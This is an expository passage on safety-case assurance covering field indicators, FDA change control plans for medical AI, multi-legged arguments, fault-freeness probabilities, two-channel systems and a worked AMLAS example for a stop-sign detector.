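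Suppose a city allows electric scooters on its roads. Engineers would add scooter riders to the description of what the detector may encounter. If scooter riders appeared in only 40 of the 200,000 training pictures, the claim that the data covers all common road users would no longer hold. The engineers would need more pictures of scooter riders, a separate miss rate for them and probably a retrained model, which would lead to the repeat tests in the table.

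Carlan and colleagues focus on arguments about whether the data is sufficient. Their method can help engineers find the claims that a known change affects, but someone still has to notice the change, such as the arrival of scooters.

### Field indicators that trigger a reassessment

To notice such changes, companies collect data from products in use. This works best if engineers decide in advance which results would cast doubt on the argument. In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) proposes that engineers record thresholds for selected safety requirements in "safety contracts" and compare them with operational data, so that they can reassess the argument throughout the product's life.

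Suppose a company has 200 of the fuel valves. At one failure per million hours, its yearly inspections should find an average of 1.75 stuck valves. If the average were 4, each valve's failure rate would be too high for the SIL 2 band. The company could therefore reassess the argument whenever inspectors find five or more stuck valves in a year.

If the assumed failure rate is correct, this will happen by chance in about one year in 30. If the true rate is three times higher, the company has only about a 60% chance of crossing the threshold in any one year, so it should also check totals over several years. Once it establishes that the rate has tripled, it can restore the original probability of failure by inspecting the valves every four months while engineers find out why they stick.

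An indicator like this works only if people report what they find. If a technician frees a stuck valve with a hammer and records a successful test, the count looks better than it should.

It can be hard to tell in service whether a learned component's output was wrong, but engineers can often monitor the conditions of use. The runway detector described earlier misses 1 runway in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog. If its safety argument allows at most 1 miss in 500 overall, the share of landings in fog must stay below about 19%. An airline can check this share from weather reports without knowing which runways the detector missed. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from another cause, such as a scratched lens, would need a different indicator.

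Indicators should also cover human behaviour. The pump's manufacturer could record how often nurses override the dose limit, and the train operator could measure how quickly drivers cancel the buzzer. Each threshold needs a named person who must act by a set deadline when the product crosses it. Otherwise the company may collect years of warnings without anyone revisiting the safety argument.

### Change control plans for medical AI

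Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety. This is a burden for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain a model often. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

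FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA's 2025 edition under the same title, which is the current one, keeps the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from more types of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. In general, the device must keep its intended use and the conditions and patients it is approved for.
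- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and update devices in use. It sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

If a retrained model fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version, unless it can trace the failure to a cause outside the plan and then repeat the tests. FDA also asks what will trigger retraining, how the manufacturer will monitor the device in use, and whether it can restore an earlier version. Plans may include automatic updates, but FDA notes that these add complexity and suggests setting limits on them.

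FDA's guidance includes invented examples that show where a plan's limits lie:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and the share of emergencies it detects stays within an agreed margin | The retrained model can also predict emergencies, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specifications | It accepts images from a heat-sensing camera, or patients use it themselves |
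| Software that recommends ventilator settings | The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition | The manufacturer does the same retraining but judges the results against a different standard from the one agreed |

The ventilator example shows that FDA approves the method as well as the change. The retrained model does not yet exist when FDA reviews the plan, so FDA has to judge whether the planned tests would reveal a bad model. The plan is a process measure that requires the manufacturer to produce new product evidence before each release, and it is only as strong as the planned tests and their pass criteria.

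Other regulators are moving in a similar direction. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how to adopt such plans. The European Union's AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. For devices that use generative AI, FDA (2026) was still asking in August for comments on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

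### Fibresolve, an approved example

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA's decision on "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", dated 7 November 2025, authorized the plan (FDA, 2025).

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the plan. The team includes staff of the manufacturer, Imvaria. The paper attributes the plan to the device's original authorization in 2024, but this does not match FDA's record of the later decision.

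Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two models' results. If the lung-capacity measurement is missing, the software uses version 1.

The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose scans had not been used in training. Version 2 detected the disease in 44.6% of the patients who had it, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of those who did not, compared with 86.6%. The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points, and version 2 passed easily. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

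This is good evidence that the update did not make the device much worse, but weak evidence that it improved it. The two versions disagreed on only 10 patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 corrected 8 of version 1's mistakes and made 2 new ones, so even an update that improves both averages can harm some patients. Neither version was much use for patients whose lungs still worked well, because each detected only 11.8% of those with the disease.

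A margin of 10 points would also be risky if manufacturers compared each version only with the one before. Three updates that each lost 4 points could all pass, although the device would have lost 12 points in total. FDA therefore asks manufacturers to compare a new version with both the original device and the version just before it.

Another problem is that if a team tests many versions on the same patients, one may pass by luck. FDA therefore asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. Imvaria tested both versions on the same patients, which made the comparison more precise because differences between patients could not distort it. For version 3, it could compare all three versions on patients whose scans it has never used.

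## Combining the two lines of argument

Suppose the manufacturer of the infusion pump has a report of tests in which the pump never gave an overdose, and a record that an independent engineer wrote those tests. The manufacturer has to explain in the safety argument what the record adds to the report. Process evidence can show that a particular test result is trustworthy. It can also form a separate line of argument for the same claim, or be a reason to believe that the program has no dangerous faults at all.

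### Process evidence as support for one test result

Take the claim that the pump's dose routine never returns more than the drug's limit of 400 milligrams. The evidence is a report of 200 unit tests, all of which passed. A careful reader could still have at least three doubts about that report:

| Doubt | What could go wrong | Process evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tests? | The programmer took the expected results from the code, so the tests repeat any mistake in it | A test plan by another engineer that links each expected result to a requirement |
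| Which version did they run on? | A later edit removed the limit | The same digital fingerprint of the program in the test report and the release record |
| Does the test tool notice failures? | The tool counts a crash as a pass | A trial in which engineers planted ten overdoses and the tool reported all ten |

Together, these answers make up a confidence argument, a side argument for why readers can trust the test report. Engineers usually keep it separate so that the main argument covers only patients and doses. In Goal Structuring Notation, they can mark the arrow between the claim and the report with a small black square that refers to the confidence argument.

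Writing down the doubts also shows which process evidence is irrelevant. A certificate that the company follows an approved development process resolves none of the three doubts. But one missing record can make a strong result useless. If nobody knows which version passed the 200 tests, the test report does not support any claim about the pump in the hospital.

A simple calculation shows how much such a record can matter. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a program is either fault-free or fails on more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and sees a 5% chance that the test tool misses every failure. If the tool is broken, a faulty program will pass any number of tests. However long the testing continues, the assessor's probability that the program is faulty can't fall below

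0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 4.8%

If planting overdoses reduces the doubt about the tool to 1%, this floor also drops to about 1%. Checking the tool for an afternoon can therefore be more useful than running tests for another month.

### Two legs under one claim

Engineers can also support a claim with two complete arguments, or legs, in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested one leg based on proof and another based on statistical testing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides part of a fictional robot maker's safety case between physical limits on the robot and checks on its code.

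Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a mathematical model of an assessor's beliefs to test whether a second leg always adds confidence. In their model, the claim is that a safety function fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. In one leg, the function passes thousands of tests without a failure. In the other, engineers verify that the program meets its specification.

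The testing leg depends on the oracle that judges the results, and the proof leg depends on the specification. Either could be wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumption that every program passes the tests if the oracle is wrong, and passes the proof if the specification is wrong. They then calculate the assessor's doubt, which is the probability that the claim is false even though both legs succeeded. The table shows three of their examples.

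| Assessor's beliefs beforehand | Doubt after proof alone | Doubt after tests alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification 65% likely to be right, oracle 50%, and a 10% chance that both are wrong | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Specification 80% likely to be right, oracle 80%, and a 10% chance that both are wrong | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Both almost certainly right, but if one is wrong, the other almost always is too | 3.4% | 0.04% | 3.3% |

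In the first example, the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt, reducing it from 12% to 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would have given a much lower figure, 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. Even the 4.5% depends on the assessor's favourable assumption that the specification and the oracle have only a 10% chance of both being wrong. If their errors were independent, that chance would be 17.5%, and the same formula would give a doubt of 6.9%. A 25% chance would give 9.1%.

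The assessor in the second example expects the two errors to occur together more often than by chance. This assumption seems more realistic, because the same engineers often write the specification and decide what counts as a correct test result. With it, adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

The third example is the surprising one. The tests alone leave a doubt of 0.04%, and adding a successful proof raises it to 3.3%, about 90 times as much. The proof is good news on its own, since it reduces the assessor's initial doubt from 20% to 3.4%. It does harm only in combination with the tests, for the following reason:

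1. Before seeing any evidence, the assessor thinks the program probably fails rarely enough, but gives it less than a 1% chance of having no faults.
2. A program with faults should almost never pass a proof against a correct specification. The assessor therefore expected the proof to fail.
3. When it succeeds, a wrong specification becomes a much more likely explanation. Its probability rises from 0.03% to 3.9%.
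4. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, so the assessor can no longer rely on the tests.

Littlewood and Wright found this example by a computer search and doubt that real experts hold such beliefs, particularly the near-certainty that the specification is right. They could not find a reverse case, in which failure-free tests lower the confidence already gained from a successful proof. The example still shows that an argument with two legs can be weaker than one leg alone. This contradicts the comparison with hardware that makes two legs seem attractive, since a system that needs only one of its two channels to work is always at least as reliable as the better channel.

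If a large program passes its proof at the first attempt, engineers should suspect the specification. They can plant a fault in the program and see whether the proof then fails. They can also make the legs of the argument less dependent on each other by using different sources. For the infusion pump, one team could write the specification from the drug's licence while pharmacists independently work out the correct doses for the tests.

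### Process evidence as a reason to believe a program is fault-free

Neither approach explains how a strict process could support a very low failure rate. Rushby (2009) illustrates the puzzle with aviation in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. DO-178B sets 57 objectives for software at level C, 65 at level B and 66 at level A. Aircraft engineers associate these levels with failure rates of about 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per hour. Level A adds only one objective to level B, the strict coverage measure MC/DC, and it is hard to see why meeting it should make failures 100 times rarer.

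Rushby's answer builds on an idea of Bev Littlewood's. Extra checking can give people more reason to believe that the program has no dangerous faults, even if it does not make failures rarer by any particular factor. A program that is fault-free in this sense will never fail dangerously in its intended use, however long it runs. This is stronger than meeting the requirements, because the requirements may be wrong. Nobody can be certain that a program is fault-free, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is.

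Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine this probability with test results. Suppose the process evidence for an emergency shutdown function persuades an assessor that it is 90% likely to be fault-free. If it does have faults, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability *q*. The function then passes 1,000 realistic, independent tests without a failure. The chance that it fails on the next demand follows in three steps:

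- A fault-free function is certain to pass, and a faulty one passes with probability (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance of a function being faulty and passing is therefore 0.1 × (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰.
- The overall chance of passing is 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰.
- Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that a function which has passed is faulty. Multiplying this by *q* gives the chance of failure on the next demand:

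0.1 × *q* × (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰)

The assessor doesn't know *q*, but can try different values:

| If faulty, the function fails on | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 demands | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 in 100,000 |

The chance of failure peaks at about 4 in 100,000, when *q* is close to 1 in 1,000. If *q* were much larger, the tests would almost certainly have revealed the fault, and if it were much smaller, the fault would rarely cause a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the assessor's doubt over many values of *q* cannot make the result worse. The assessor therefore needs to estimate only the probability that the function is fault-free, not how likely each failure rate is.

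That number makes a large difference. The next table gives the worst case after the same 1,000 tests for different beliefs.

| Belief that the function is fault-free | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | No useful bound |
| 50% | 28 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 0.4 in 100,000 |

With a belief of zero, the formula reduces to *q*. An assessor who was sure from the start that the function fails on half of all demands would still believe it after 1,000 passes. The method allows any starting belief about *q*, even one this absurd, so it gives no useful limit. The formula for failure-free trials still supports the claim of fewer than 3 failures in 1,000 demands at 95% confidence, but that confidence level isn't the probability that the claim is true.

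The belief that a system is fault-free also helps when the system will be used for a long time. If it will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime, an assessor who wants 90% confidence that it will never fail would normally need to show a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per demand. A 90% belief that it is fault-free gives at least the same confidence without showing a failure probability. But Strigini and Povyakalo don't think users or regulators would accept that belief alone. There is still a 10% chance that the program has faults, and it might then fail on as many as 1% of flights, so developers still need tests or experience to rule this out.

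Experience in service can strengthen the argument gradually. Suppose a carmaker's assessor gives a new braking program a 50% chance of being fault-free. If the whole fleet then drives for a year without a failure, the chance of another failure-free year is more than 80% even in the worst case. An initial belief of 90% raises that chance to more than 95%. Confidence falls for predictions further into the future and eventually returns to the initial belief, because one failure-free year provides little evidence about the next fifty. The value of *q* that is most pessimistic about the next demand may be optimistic for another prediction, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each one.

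Process evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In slides titled *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, Rushby (2013) considers a nuclear protection system that is allowed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. If process evidence justified a 90% belief that the software is fault-free, testers would only have to show that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands if it has faults, which takes about 3,000 trials. This calculation multiplies the 10% probability of faults by the 1 in 1,000 failure rate, so it is valid only if the assessor's beliefs about the two are independent.

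### Two channels, one of them possibly fault-free

Belief that a channel is fault-free is particularly useful when a system has a complex main channel and a simple backup. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which assessors were examining in the early 1990s, has this structure, and either channel can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody wanted to claim that it was fault-free. Instead, its failure rate had to be no higher than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

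As Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two channels, because a demand that is difficult for one may be difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prove that they can multiply the failure probability of the main channel by the probability that the backup is not fault-free. The proof is short:

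1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A fault-free backup never fails, so the backup must have a fault.
2. To be cautious, assume that a faulty backup fails every time the main channel does.
3. The system then fails exactly when the main channel fails and the backup has a fault.
4. Whether the backup has a fault does not change from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows both probabilities, a failure of the main channel on this demand therefore reveals nothing about the backup, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

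If the main channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. Nobody has to measure how often the channels fail together, which tests usually can't establish.

The argument requires that each channel can make the plant safe by itself and that the two share almost no equipment. The backup's requirements must also be correct, because a backup designed to act at the wrong temperature is not fault-free, even if it works as designed. Finally, no one can have found a fault in the finished backup. If final testing reveals one, Littlewood and Rushby say the developer must replace the whole channel, because repairing it would not restore the claim.

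The fourth step also assumes that the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice, the assessor has only beliefs about them, and one discovery can change both. If the main channel fails in a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, the designers of the backup may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that some shared cause defeats both channels:

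chance of system failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × 1/1,000 × 1/100

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, which is also the lowest figure that British guidance recommends claiming for shared causes in civil nuclear systems. The total is then about 2 in 100,000, half of it from the shared causes. If engineers improved each channel to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000, and only stronger evidence about shared causes could then improve the claim.

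The Airbus A340 that ran critically low on fuel in 2005 shows how such a cause can disable a simple backup. A separate device could generate its own low-fuel warning, but the warning computer ignored it because the main fuel computers had not reported that both had failed. Even a fault-free device would therefore have given the crew no warning.

Assessors who prefer to state their confidence in each figure can use a related rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose they are 95% confident that the main channel fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the backup's chance of having a fault is below 1 in 10,000. They can then be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The rule sets no limit on the failure rate in the remaining 15% of cases, which may account for most of the risk.

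A backup can also act when it shouldn't. Each channel can shut down the reactor on its own, so adding a second one creates another source of needless shutdowns. A needless reactor shutdown mainly costs money, but an infusion pump that stops without reason can harm the patient. The safety argument then needs a separate claim about needless shutdowns.

### Where the numbers for belief come from

The weak point of all these results is that they depend on a probability somebody has to supply. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A software expert assesses comparatively few programs in a career and may never find out whether any of them was fault-free.

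Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, also distinguishes two meanings of a probability of perfection. A 99% probability can mean that 99 out of 100 programs developed in the same way would be fault-free, or that an assessor is 99% confident that one particular program is. Evidence about a company's process bears most directly on the first meaning. To apply it to a particular program, the assessor has to explain why that program is typical of the others.

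One possible source is the developer's record with similar products, but the earlier example of 20 successful programs showed that even a perfect record is weak evidence about the next one. Nor can anyone be sure that the old programs were fault-free, since some faults may not have been found. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest a weaker property, which Zhao calls "quasi-perfection". A program has it if its failure rate is so close to zero that the difference hardly matters. In a later paper, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the two-channel result to quasi-perfect backups.

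The other source is the share of faults that reviews and tests usually catch. Suppose a team expects a small program to have an average of two faults before verification, and each fault has the same independent chance of being caught. If the checks catch 95%, an average of 0.1 faults remain, and the usual formula for rare events gives a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, that the program has none. The probability is 70% with the 82% catch rate that Fagan reported for inspections at Aetna, and 42% with the 57% average from other research. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is then about 4, 14 or 35 in 100,000, so the result varies almost ninefold across plausible catch rates.

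Littlewood and Rushby admit that, because the idea is new, nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. They cite a suggested range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a simple, formally verified channel has a fault, and use the cautious figure, 1 in 100, in their example. Even that is a strong claim, given that Csmith found errors in a partly verified compiler and researchers found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems. Those programs were far more complex than a reactor's backup channel, but most of their bugs were outside the proofs, in places where a simple program can have mistakes too.

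In his 2013 slides, Rushby gives two possible explanations for aviation's good record. The DO-178B process may be so effective that software at the strictest level has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of containing a dangerous fault. Or that chance may be closer to 1 in 10,000, and manufacturers' extensive testing of complete aircraft ensures that any remaining faults rarely cause failures. Rushby doesn't know which is true, so aviation's record doesn't show that the process would work as well without the testing.

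*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to check whether the theory's predictions of failure-free operation come true. Until there is good evidence of this kind, a 90% belief in fault-freeness is a judgement that the safety argument has to justify.

### Critics and defenders of quantified confidence

Some researchers want to go further and calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. An assessor assigns a number to each piece of evidence and to each step of reasoning, and a program works out the confidence in the top claim. Nešić et al. (2021) describe the idea behind such methods as accepting a claim once the calculated belief exceeds a threshold set in advance.

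The main argument for them is that assessors have to make these judgements anyway. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that safety claims are rarely certain and that expert judgement will probably remain important in assessing them, and conclude that confidence deserves formal treatment. An assessor who writes "sufficiently reliable" has also made a judgement about probability, but other people can't easily check it or see what would change it.

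Critics doubt that the calculations are practical or that people should trust the results. Graydon and Holloway examined many of the proposed methods in 2017 and reported that the papers "present no empirical evidence of scalability". Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, respond with estimates for an argument of about 350 boxes, a typical size for published examples. They compare three methods:

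| Method | Typical number of decisions | Typical hours | Hours in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus, their own method, which uses verbal levels of belief | 390 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network, which uses probabilities | 480 | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates a judgement from the confidence in it | 735 | 26 | 34 |

If these figures are right, the time required is not a serious objection, since two or three days' work is little compared with the 92 working days that the argument for CERN's collider took. But Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition, allowing 5 minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step of reasoning. In the typical case, judging the 132 pieces of evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours estimated for Certus. If an assessor needed half an hour to judge each test report or proof, the total would rise to about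 68 hours. The third method looks slow mainly because it requires two 5-minute judgements about each piece of evidence. Diemert also works for a company that sells tools for managing safety arguments. The study is a useful start, but it does not test whether any of the methods gives the right answer.

Littlewood and Wright take a position between the two sides. They consider probability the right way to represent uncertainty, but regard their results as a strong warning against naive trust in calculated confidence. Their model surprised them even though it had only six variables. Because they had worked out the formulas by hand, they could explain why a successful proof sometimes lowered confidence, whereas someone who had typed the same beliefs into a program would have seen only the final number.

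It is also harder to be confident in a long argument. If a top claim depends on 20 independent claims and an assessor is 99% confident in each, the confidence that all of them are true is only 82%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and says that very high confidence in the lowest-level claims will probably be hard to reach, particularly for claims that involve judgements about the future. It raises the possibility that several diverse arguments for the same claim could help. Littlewood and Wright's examples suggest that such arguments would help much less if they all relied on the same assumption, for example that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

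Calculated confidence is easier to defend as a way to find weak points than as a pass mark. For the shutdown function, a developer could report the worst-case chance of failure for beliefs of 50%, 90% and 99% instead of choosing one. If the plant can tolerate 30 failures in 100,000 demands, all three beliefs lead to the same decision, so nobody needs to argue about them. If it can tolerate only 5, the decision depends on whether a belief of about 90% is justified, so the assessor can spend the remaining time on the reviews and proofs behind that figure.

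## Worked example: a stop-sign detector for an automated vehicle

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how the two lines of argument combine when the component is a trained model. The example follows a self-driving car's stop-sign detector from its safety requirements to its verification. BSI, the British standards body, published it to show how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, which lets developers choose design changes, process measures or both if they can argue that the combination works. The example describes one pass through the work, but Hawkins expects a real project to repeat each stage many times.

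### Hazards and requirements

A camera sends pictures, or frames, to the detector, which draws a box around each sign and names its type. The results update a database of nearby objects, and a decision component uses the database to decide when to brake. Three kinds of error are dangerous:

- **Missed sign.** The car enters a junction without stopping.
- **False sign.** The detector mistakes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, and the car behind runs into the braking car.
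- **Misplaced sign.** The car brakes abruptly on a motorway for a sign that applies only to drivers leaving it.

Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many frames it needs and how far it takes to brake. This leads to a requirement for each error:

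- The detector finds a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it reports one in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The BSI wording of the 1% requirement is ambiguous, so the version here follows *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which works through the same example. Neither version gives the acceptable number of missed signs, so a reader can't check whether 95% is strict enough. The 80-metre distance is easier to check. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop in that distance from just under 50 mph if it recognizes the sign immediately.

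### Mean average precision

These requirements concern what happens on the road, but engineers test the model on labelled pictures. Hawkins therefore translates all three into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Engineers calculate it as follows:

1. They compare each predicted box with the true one by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If both are 40 pixels square and one is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so the overlap is 0.6. A box counts as correct if the overlap exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5.
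2. They calculate precision, the share of reported signs that are real, and recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports.
3. They repeat this for different confidence thresholds. With a lower threshold, the detector reports more of the real signs but usually also more false ones.
4. They plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision, and a perfect detector scores 1. The mean average precision is the average over all types of sign, which here means only stop signs.

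### The six stages of AMLAS

The argument follows a method called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. In each stage, engineers collect evidence and use it to fill in a template for one part of the safety argument. For the stop-sign detector, the stages are:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the car, its surroundings and the detector's job, and set the three requirements above.
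2. **Requirements.** They translate these into the target of 0.90 and list the conditions in which the detector must meet it. The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.
3. **Data.** They collect about 52,000 pictures from German roads, showing 43 classes of sign, and set aside 20% of each class for internal tests. They remove signs that the UK doesn't use and add artificial rain, fog and glare to some pictures.
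4. **Learning.** They start from a network trained for a self-driving truck, train many candidates and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model prepare separate test data, with difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen model meets the target up to a haze level of 0.5.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the model on the car's own computer and monitor whether their assumptions still hold in use.

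The BSI example ends after verification. Paterson and colleagues add the last stage, in which the car's computer needs a lighter version of the model, with weights stored less precisely. This can make the model worse, so they repeat the verification on that computer.

Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS, so the example isn't an independent test of the method. An independent team applied AMLAS in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety argument for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians.

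### Sorting the measures

The table sorts the example's main measures and gives the claim that each can support.

| Measure | Kind | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The car rejects pictures that are too dark or noisy and can switch to a safe state | Design | The model judges only pictures of the kind it can handle |
| The decision component uses several frames of each sign | Design | The car can still stop if the detector misses the sign in one frame |
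| The car compares the camera's result with its location | Design | A second source can correct the camera |
| The team trains the model on artificial rain, fog and glare | Design | The model makes fewer mistakes in bad weather |
| The team sets data requirements and checks the pictures against them | Process | The pictures represent the conditions of use |
| Labellers receive training, and someone checks a random sample of their boxes | Process | The boxes used to train and judge the model are accurate |
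| Developers keep a log of their decisions | Process | The choice of model has a stated reason |
| Other people create the verification data | Process | Developers did not tune the model to the test |
| Testers add haze until the model falls below the target | Process | The model meets the target up to a known haze level |

Hawkins mentions location data only as a possibility, in connection with false signs. The development log is the weakest evidence for safety, because a well-explained decision can still produce a poor detector. The haze test is the most direct evidence, because it tests the model itself.

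In AMLAS, the arguments about data and training are confidence arguments attached to the main claim. Trained labellers, for instance, make a measured miss rate more believable without lowering it.

### When several frames help

Suppose the car recognizes a stop sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 10 frames, and the detector misses it in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the car overlooks about 1 sign in 16,000. With 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles, that is one overlooked sign in roughly 300,000 miles.

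Now suppose that 4% of approaches are in thick fog, and that the detector misses the sign in every frame there but in only 1% of frames elsewhere. It still finds the sign in 95% of all frames, so it meets the requirement. But the car overlooks 1 sign in 25, or two per 1,000 miles, and using 100 frames instead of 10 would not help.

Real detectors behave more like the second case. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) consider independent misses unrealistic because results from nearby frames are highly correlated. In their example, a detector loses a tracked car for three frames. If the tracking program assumes independent misses at a rate of 5%, the estimated probability that the car exists falls from 99.9% to 11%. If it allows for persistent misses, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

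Long runs of misses can be fatal. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, those 14 frames last less than half a second, and low sun can dazzle a camera for longer than that. Assuming that each frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss would therefore understate the risk, because it gives 14 misses in a row a probability of less than one in a billion billion.

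Because one model judges all ten frames, it can repeat the same mistake in each, just as ten copies of the same program would. To reveal this problem, engineers should add a process measure that counts missed signs per approach as well as missed frames, separately for fog, rain and glare. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for a car's perception, explains that hazards arise from sequences of errors. The conditions need separate counts because the relationship between single-frame errors and dangerous sequences can change with the weather.

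Closing the gap requires a design change, such as a map of stop signs combined with satellite positioning, since fog affects neither. If the map lacks 1% of signs, whatever the weather, the car misses about 1 sign in 2,500 instead of 1 in 25. This works only if the car stops for a mapped sign that its camera can't see. If the car uses the map only to confirm what the camera detects, it will make fewer false stops but miss more signs, because it will ignore a new sign until someone adds it to the map.

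False detections raise the same issue. At 10 frames a second, a 1% error rate allows 360 false detections an hour. Requiring a detection in 6 out of 10 frames removes nearly all of them if the errors are independent. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may cause a false detection in every frame, so engineers also need to count false stops per 1,000 miles on real roads.

### What the single metric can hide

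Hawkins and colleagues warn in the AMLAS guidance that relying too much on one measure can produce systems that pass the test but behave in unintended ways. The average precision target of 0.90 has this weakness. A detector could find 90% of stop signs, place them perfectly and never report a false one. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its average precision would be 0.90 and it would pass. But it would miss the sign in 10% of frames, twice as many as the 95% requirement allows.

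The metric also summarizes all confidence thresholds, while the car uses only one. If the developers set a high threshold to avoid false stops, the car may miss many signs that the detector would have reported at a lower one. Averaging over types of sign can hide an even larger failure, since a model that scores 0.95 on 42 types and zero on stop signs has a mean of 0.93. Hawkins avoids this by setting the target for stop signs alone, but someone reading a test report should check that the figure isn't an average over all 43 types.

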